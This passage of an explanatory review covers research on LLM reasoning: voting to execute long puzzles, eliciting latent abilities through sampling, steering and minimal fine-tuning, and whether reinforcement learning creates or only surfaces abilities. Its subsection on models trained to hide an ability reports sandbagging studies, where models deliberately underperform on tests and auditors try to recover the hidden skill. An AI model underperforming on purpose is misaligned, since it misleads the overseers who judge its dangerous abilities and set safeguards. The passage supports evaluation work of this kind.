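If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where k is the required lead in votes. At 99% accuracy per answer, requiring a three-vote lead results in about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of solving the 20-disc puzzle. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long runs need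 few extra votes per move.

This result is about execution, because people supplied the strategy and divided up the task, and software passed the position from one call to the next. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that models playing Checker Jumping were almost always right in most positions but wrong more than half the time in a few. In those few, taking a majority vote over more answers only makes the wrong one more likely to win. The main cause was miscounting long rows of identical checkers, where o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Different models had trouble with different positions, which suggests that the positions are not inherently too hard.

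o4-mini solved longer checker puzzles when it predicted eight moves at a time from the current position and the one before it, and the predictions were combined by voting. With 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, it succeeded in 76% of runs, whereas voting on single moves had failed beyond 11 of each colour. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of runs with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves. The method uses many tokens, about 7 million for each o4-mini attempt at the 195-move puzzle.

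### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Newer models still fail on long puzzles when they work alone. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain puzzle size. They argue that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching. But small errors can also produce a sudden collapse, as their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies.

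The drop in reasoning effort that Apple observed doesn't always occur either. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at a set of block-stacking tasks, and the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps.

Tests with tools distinguish more clearly between knowing a method and carrying it out. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on an artificial task whose depth, the number of steps in a chain, can be adjusted. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten out of ten problems at depth 15 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six, and their accuracy collapsed on much deeper problems. When they could write and run code, they solved 50 and 49 out of 50 at depth 127. The models could evidently work out what to do, but could not do it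 reliably without running code.

Unreliable execution is also the best explanation for most of the Tower of Hanoi failures. Models can write a correct program for the puzzle, and a small model can follow a supplied strategy for a million moves when software divides the work and compares answers. The failures on River Crossing with six or more pairs came from a flaw in the test. The loops in the 2025 experiments are the best evidence of a deeper problem, which is that a model may be able to state a procedure but not apply it from an unfamiliar position. That weakness in particular models does not show that language models in general cannot reason. Marcus's complaint about reliability still applies to a model working without tools or checks, since one error per thousand moves would spoil most ten-disc attempts.

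## How much ability goes unseen until a model is fine-tuned?

A model that fails a task under an ordinary prompt may still have the ability the task requires. Researchers call such an ability latent and use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show it. The evidence for a latent ability is strongest when a method improves a model's results while supplying almost no new information. For example, improvement in mathematics from a different way of picking tokens is better evidence than improvement from training on thousands of worked answers, which can teach the model mathematics.

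### Better sampling, with no training

A base model chooses each token partly by chance, so it can easily end up following an unlikely line of reasoning. A common remedy is to sample at low temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable at every step. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) instead favour answers that are probable as a whole. They raise the probability of each complete answer to some power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

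Suppose a model can give four answers. One starts with word A and has a probability of 40%, and the other three start with word B and have a probability of 20% each. Ordinary sampling starts with B 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the two words, as a low temperature can, raises this to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead gives 0.16 for A's answer and 0.04 for each of B's, so the sampler starts with A and reaches the most probable answer 57% of the time.

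A model has too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du approximate this calculation. After the model writes a block of text, their algorithm picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The algorithm then keeps or discards the new version depending mainly on how probable the two versions are, without checking whether either answer is correct. It repeats this ten times per block.

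The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba. They compared it with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
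| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature, a standard setting, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500, which means much of the base model's apparent weakness came from how it was sampled. Karan and Du also report a lead of 59.8 points over reinforcement learning on HumanEval with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. That lead overstates their method's advantage, because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling also generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

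Power sampling did little for harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which tested two Qwen3 base models on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. It was no better overall than always taking the most probable token, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Changing the first word of the response helped the smaller model more. Its trained version began its responses with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word, which has no mathematical content, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained version's 19.3%.

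### Steering a model from inside

Researchers can also make a certain kind of behaviour more likely by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal representation of a token. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors to investigate what reasoning models have learned that their base models lack.

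Researchers sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a vector that would make the base model produce that kind of step when added to its internal activity. The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal activity determined which vector to add, and the base model wrote the token.

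For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this closed an average of about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model, although the vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The largest, with 32 billion weights, rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the reasoning model scored 97.2%. On MATH-500 it closed 60% of the gap. Random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy below the base model's.

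The same method recovered only 11% of the gap for four models trained by distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be a poor way to capture what distillation changes. The result for reinforcement learning also doesn't show that the base model could reason this well by itself, because the reasoning model decided when to steer and the researchers had fitted the vectors to its choice of tokens.

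### One example, or thirteen numbers

A model can also improve substantially from very little training content. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when it was trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Many other problems worked nearly as well. One of the problems asked for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it, and the answer used for marking was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of about 12.7).

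The model trained on only one problem, but it attempted that problem more than a million times. Its score on other problems kept rising long after it had mastered this one, so it was not just learning the answer. Early in training, the answer hardly mattered. When the researchers set it to 929,725, which the model almost never produced, the score still reached 64.4%. Training without any rewards, using only the term in the objective that encourages varied output, gave 63.4%. About 27 of the roughly 38 points gained therefore needed no feedback on correctness.

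Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to format. Before training, the model responded to one algebra problem by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. They also found that some examples, including the sail problem, improved more than format. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less, going from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and only to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems.

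Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited how much the model could change rather than how many problems it saw. They froze the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained just 13 numbers, each of which scales a fixed, partly random adjustment to those weights. Whatever the model learned from thousands of training problems had to fit into these 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short sentence.

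Reinforcement learning on these 13 numbers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. However, Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from another team's tests, which would make the gain only about three points. On MATH-500, a harder test with more room for improvement, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%. Across six mathematics tests, training the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights. The untrained scores on these tests also come from the other team, so part of the gains may be due to differences in how the two teams ran the tests.

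Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the extra information the model has to absorb. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per attempt, and all of it concerns success. A worked solution contains far more information, including choices of wording unrelated to the mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token. They suggest that the model already stored the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same result.

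### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding attempts at random, which provides no information about the task, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. By contrast, Olmo 2 improved only with correct rewards, and Llama 3.1 only with rewards that were at least somewhat informative.

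The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change the model. Under random rewards, this limit tends to strengthen the model's existing habits. If those habits are good but the model follows them only some of the time, its score rises. Other researchers dispute that the limit is responsible.

The low starting score is also part of the explanation. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming reinforcement learning improves reasoning should first show that it beats prompting a base model with a few examples, which requires no training.

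A more serious suspicion is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's enormous pretraining data probably included problems from MATH-500 and similar tests, so its results on those tests may be unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Those answers would still be latent in the model, but retrieving them would reveal little about its ability to solve new problems.

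Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by generating new arithmetic word problems. They took versions of Olmo 2 saved at different points in its training and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Version of Olmo 2 | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Very low | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
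| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly into the next stage, on selected data | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

Memorised test problems cannot explain the average gain of 26.8 points. But the eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four contributed little to the gain. Across twelve versions from that later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Some of the most striking results are the best of many runs. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, which random rewards were meant to exclude, so the averages are better evidence.

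The instructions in the prompt mattered more than the problems. Mao and colleagues replaced the text of each training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. They suggest that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to strengthen. They leave open whether this is real integration of knowledge or just a more reliable way of writing answers.

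### Does fine-tuning mainly teach format?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Other researchers found at about the same time that such training changes only a few of the tokens a model chooses. In 2025, Yixin Ye and colleagues reported that about a thousand examples were also enough to bring out long mathematical reasoning.

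Later work has measured how much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model's answers a strict score, which counted correct answers only if they were inside the required tags, and a lenient score, which counted them with or without the tags. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score changed much less. Most of the early improvement therefore came from the model learning to put its answers inside the tags.

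Du and colleagues then looked for the internal features that training had strengthened. Most concerned arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of new steps. Adding these features to the untrained model brought its strict score to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's. But when they continued training for another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model was solving more problems, not just formatting its answers better.

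So the 2023 hypothesis describes short fine-tuning runs fairly well, at least in mathematics. It describes distillation less well, if Venhoff and colleagues are right that distilled models acquire kinds of reasoning their base models lacked.

### Models trained to hide an ability

In all these experiments, nobody knows in advance what the model can really do. Researchers can solve this problem by training a model to do badly on a test while keeping the underlying ability, and confirming that the ability is still there. They can then measure how much of it each method recovers.

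Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test as a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models based on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3, two of which hid an ability, and another team had to identify which ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that hid an ability, but training on demonstrations of other tasks did not.

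The investigators still got only two of the five models right. One difficulty was that a demonstration sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any ability. So a gain after training is poor evidence that a model was hiding an ability, but it suggests that ordinary models may also score below their ability on a standard test.

Other experiments also show that very little data is needed. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, a team led by Ryan Greenblatt found in 2024 that fine-tuning reliably restores hidden abilities. A 2025 study led by Felix Hofstätter found that prompting could also work on some tasks, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Without changing any weights, Le and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it held back, then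 set one or a few internal quantities to their values from the honest answers. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right adjustment. The method failed on models whose developers had used a more robust way to hide abilities, and it was fragile for code.

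Fine-tuning may have more trouble revealing abilities that a model wasn't trained to hide. A model trained to hide an ability still has a complete, working version of it, so a little training can bring it back. Pretraining can instead leave an ability half-formed, with no working version to restore. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that deliberately underperforms without being trained to might also resist retraining in a way that theirs did not. Their tests had clear right answers, and both models that hid an ability in the main contest came from the same original model. Testers also need correct demonstrations to train on, which are hard to get for tasks that few people can do.

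### Forecasting from smaller models

Fine-tuning a small model may also reveal an ability before larger models show it through prompting alone. On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, and accuracy rises only once models reach a certain size, which is hard to predict. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that fine-tuning on a task lowers this size, and that more training data lowers it further. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it towards zero data to estimate when larger models would succeed with prompting alone. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would do better than guessing.

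Mao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though they compared versions of one model from different stages of pretraining rather than models of different sizes. Two versions of Olmo 2 both initially scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after identical training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. The stage at which this training becomes effective also varies by task. One version from partway through pretraining reached 97.5% on questions about invented facts after the same training, but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

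### What a failed test can establish

A failure under prompting alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Le and colleagues say prompting tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. This matters especially when developers test for dangerous abilities, because the results help them decide which safeguards to put in place before release. If a model scores low, they may release it with too few safeguards, and a user who finds a better prompt or fine-tunes the model may then get much more out of it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the test task itself before concluding that it lacks the ability. If training on a few correct demonstrations makes no difference, the negative result is much more convincing, although it still depends on how well the testers chose the examples and training settings.

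With enough data, however, fine-tuning teaches the task, so success no longer shows that the model already had the ability. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers after extensive training on worked examples, but it probably didn't have a hidden ability to do so when it was released in 2019. Mao and colleagues point out that researchers who study the internal activity of networks have faced this problem for years. These researchers train a small program to read some property, such as grammatical structure, from a network's activity. If the program succeeds, the network may have represented the property, or the program may have learned to work it out from its own training examples.

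One way to tell the difference is to give the same training to a comparable model that is unlikely to have the ability. In the Olmo 2 experiments, 500 steps of training with correct rewards raised the early version's score by just 0.4 points, so this amount of training could not teach arithmetic from scratch. The version from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points and must already have learned most of what it needed. But random rewards raised that version's score by only 4.3 points, so it also needed feedback about which answers were right.

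## Does further training create abilities or only make them more frequent?

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to nine in ten, someone who asks it once will say it has learned something new. A researcher who sampled the earlier version thousands of times may say it could already solve the problem. Much of the dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is about cases like this, though the two sides also disagree about some of the experimental facts.

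### How rewards change a model's answers

Reinforcement learning often has two aims, which are to earn reward and to keep the model close to the version it started from. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training then looks for the q that maximises

average of R(y) − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p₀. It is the average of ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) over answers drawn from q, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. Li and Liu derive the best possible q:

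q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.2, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The wrong answer starts out 200 times as likely as the correct one. The correct answer becomes more likely when exp(1/β) exceeds 200, which means β is below 1/ln 200, or about 0.19. The table assumes that all the model's other answers are also wrong.

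| β | Correct answer | The common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 19.9% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| 0.15 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 0.9% |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the success rate from 13% to 96%, so reweighting alone can produce a large jump in a test score. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, whatever its reward.

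The formula also implies that pass@k should never fall. On any problem the base model sometimes solves, training that followed the formula would raise the total probability of a correct answer, and so the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts. Where experiments find a fall, the cause must be a difference between real training and the formula. Real training uses only a few attempts at each problem, and the model uses the same weights for all problems, so an update for one affects the others. Many experiments also omit the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did when they compared training algorithms. Adding a small penalty left accuracy on a single attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve.

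### When is an answer within reach?

A base language model gives practically every sequence of tokens some probability, so further training could never create an ability if that meant producing answers that previously had zero probability.

Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more reliable, while creation changes the set. They offer the idea as an aid to diagnosis and give no single way to measure it.

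If a behaviour is already common, such as following a format, training only makes it more consistent. Other behaviours are rare but turn up in a large sample, like the correct answer in the example. Li and Liu regard making such a behaviour more frequent as elicitation, however large the gain. Some behaviours require a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never produces them. Training can reach these if it also changes how the model generates attempts, for instance by keeping promising partial solutions, rewarding intermediate steps or adding tools. If the model never produces a behaviour at all, the developer has to supply new information.

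To show that training created an ability, researchers need evidence that the base model failed even when given many attempts. They usually look for this evidence by comparing pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, before and after training.

### Do base models catch up?

In the best-known comparison, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They tested each model on six sets of problems, from school-level word problems to the AIME competition, with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem depending on the set. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

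The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models improved faster as the number of attempts grew and generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong AIME results also lost their early lead, which was as large as nearly 30%.

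The effect of longer training is clearest in a controlled run with a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain in single-attempt accuracy and had lost almost nothing at k = 256. Across six training algorithms, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, with some matching or slightly exceeding the base model. On the easier MATH-500, all six slightly exceeded it. The general claim that base models do better at high k is therefore too strong for these shorter runs, though it fits the longer one.

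Besides checking school-level problems by hand, Yue and colleagues tested whether the base models were just guessing correctly on harder ones. They removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest problems that remained. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guesses are even less likely to succeed in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the curves there followed a similar pattern.

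The two models solved mostly the same problems. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this check covered only two problems.

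Du and colleagues found the same thing in a smaller experiment. They tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on 29 school-level problems. The model got these wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. They suggest that text has too many possible continuations for a model to explore blindly, so it has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. Attempts that differ greatly from what it learned are usually nonsense and receive no reward.

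### Too much practice on solved problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that high-k scores fall but attributes this to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly improve its pass@256, but it continues to strengthen the approaches the model already uses most, at the expense of others that different problems may need.

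A 7-billion-weight Qwen model went through the same set of about 7,500 training problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The base model's average pass@256 was 79.7%, so stopping after five passes would have avoided only part of the loss.

Chen and colleagues then looked at problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total combines gains and losses. Chance alone would produce a few of the gains. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts without any further training.

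A comparison across whole tests avoids this selection problem. Chen and colleagues trained one version of the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. With no successes to reinforce, training made the failed attempts less likely and other approaches more likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

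They turned this into a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On three tests, it matched the base model's pass@256 or exceeded it by at most half a point. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. The results support overtraining as a major cause of the decline, but they are weaker evidence that RLVR greatly extends what a model can solve.

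### A few different decisions

Reinforcement learning (RL) may also teach a model useful choices while making its answers less varied. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* separates these effects by generating answers with the base model but using the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differ. They differed at about 4% of positions.

On 120 AIME problems, the combination got 18.4% right on a single attempt. The 4-billion-weight base model got 10.0% and the trained model got 19.3%, so the combination closed about 90% of the gap. Its answers were nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's, because each borrowed token changes what the base model writes next. When the software began with the trained model's usual first word but then used the base model's own most probable token at the same positions, accuracy reached only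 14.7%.

In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary rewording. Some started a check, such as "Wait" after a total that might have double-counted some cases. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on choosing the right token at the right place, which is consistent with the steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues.

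In a larger run, the researchers compared the three at k = 256.

| Model size | Base | Trained | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| 8 billion weights | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

Using one model or the other for each whole answer did no better than using the trained 4-billion-weight model alone, so the gain came from combining the models within an answer. The trained model had learned choices that helped with problems it could not solve by itself in 256 attempts. However, the combination's lead over the 4-billion-weight base model could be due to chance, and the combination requires running both models for every token. The researchers say their results do not show that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

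### Combining known steps

The evidence so far has concerned problems like those used in training. Further training may also create abilities by making simple steps more reliable, which can let a model complete long tasks even if none appear in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call the obstacle to completing long tasks a multiplicative barrier. If a task takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising each step's success rate to 70% raises that probability to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

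Dziri and colleagues used the same multiplication to argue that errors make long calculations fail. It also magnifies improvements. Here, making each step slightly more than twice as reliable makes the whole task about 70 times as likely to succeed.

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four artificial systems of rules, so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one, which imitates the rotors of a cipher machine, a state is three letters. Combining two states adds the letters in each position, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on, returning to A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations like this one, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

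Before training, a model failed some of the longer tasks in all 128 attempts. After training, models solved 22.6% of these tasks at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Chance is a much less likely explanation here than for problems that go from no successes to one. A model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a true success rate below about 2.3%, far short of one in eight.

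The longer tasks were also not in the training set, so the models could not have improved by repeating successful answers to them. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, roughly as predicted by multiplying the success rates on the separate steps, and a model's success on whole tasks was closely related to that product. But the tasks were short and artificial, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to format answers correctly.

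The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen models lost little. Training optimizes average performance over all problems, so a model can improve overall while losing particular skills. A similar trade-off could contribute to the falling high-k scores in mathematics.

### Searching for information

Yue and colleagues suggested that training in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again might overcome the limits they found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that could search ten paragraphs for each question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, which repeating a single search many times cannot replace. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model first has to find out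 who the director is.

The researchers trained one version with reinforcement learning on 200 questions, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples for the same questions, which they had built from notes showing the relevant passages. Each version then had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The table shows how many questions, out of 100 of each kind, each version answered correctly at least once.

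| Type of question | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what the model can do on sequential questions. They point out that the base model scored slightly higher than the trained model on a single attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%, but fell behind as the number of attempts grew, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics.

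But the differences are very small. On sequential questions, reinforcement learning gained five and lost one. If the two models were equally able, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The contrast with supervised training is stronger. The reinforcement-learning version solved nine questions that the supervised version missed, and the reverse happened once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. These results come from one model and one small search environment.

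Their explanation of the gain is also close to the position they oppose. They found that reinforcement learning shifted the model towards search strategies that more often led to correct answers, but added little to the range of strategies. In 64 attempts per question, the base model tried about 40 different search sequences and the reinforcement-learning version about 46. The supervised version tried only about 15, which may be why it could no longer answer some questions. In Li and Liu's terms, this looks more like making rare successes frequent than creating new behaviour.

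### When imitation extends a model's reach

Zhai and colleagues' supervised model could answer fewer of the sequential questions than its base model, but learning by imitation can also increase the number of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It still solved clearly more problems than the base model as k, the number of attempts per problem, grew, unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning. They concluded that this kind of training, called distillation, can teach a model new patterns of reasoning from the larger model.

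Li and Liu explain why we can't infer much from a training method's name about whether it creates new abilities. The effect of supervised training depends on its examples, which may be narrow and artificial or may contain solutions that the model would almost never find on its own. A fair comparison of methods therefore has to account for the information each one receives.

*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) shows that the way an example is written also matters. Expert solutions are often unlike anything the student model would write, and training on them can damage its existing skills. The method starts with an expert solution, cuts the current version at a random point and has the student write a new ending while it can see the expert's solution. It then accepts or rejects the rewrite using a rule that favours text the student would be likely to write without seeing that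 solution. After many repetitions, the solution should still be correct but read more like the student's own writing.

The method's target is the base model's distribution, restricted to correct answers. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula for reinforcement learning approaches this distribution as β shrinks towards zero, so supervised and reinforcement training can in principle have the same target. But reinforcement learning has to find correct answers through the model's own attempts, while this method starts from someone else's answers.

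The methods ranked in an unexpected order on hard school competition problems. The last column averages scores on chemistry, science and general knowledge tests to show how much the model forgot.

| Training of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model | Hard mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| Supervised, original expert solutions | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 41.4% |
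| Supervised, rewritten solutions | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Supervised, rewritten solutions, then reinforcement learning | 54.5% | 43.0% |

Training on the original solutions made the model worse at the subject they covered. The rewriting also has to suit the model being trained, since a Qwen model trained on solutions rewritten for an Olmo model did worse than with any of the other methods. On medical questions, though, rewriting scored slightly lower (45.8%) than a method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the expert answer (46.6%).

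The most relevant evidence that training can create abilities comes from chemistry. Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, trained on rewritten solutions, stayed ahead of its base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On one problem that the base model never solved, the trained model's success rate reached 67.2%. This is a good candidate for creation by Li and Liu's definition. But GPT-5 wrote the original chemistry solutions, so the new ability may have come from GPT-5's knowledge. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can gain new abilities this way without a stronger model to learn from.

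### Facts, or what "new" means?

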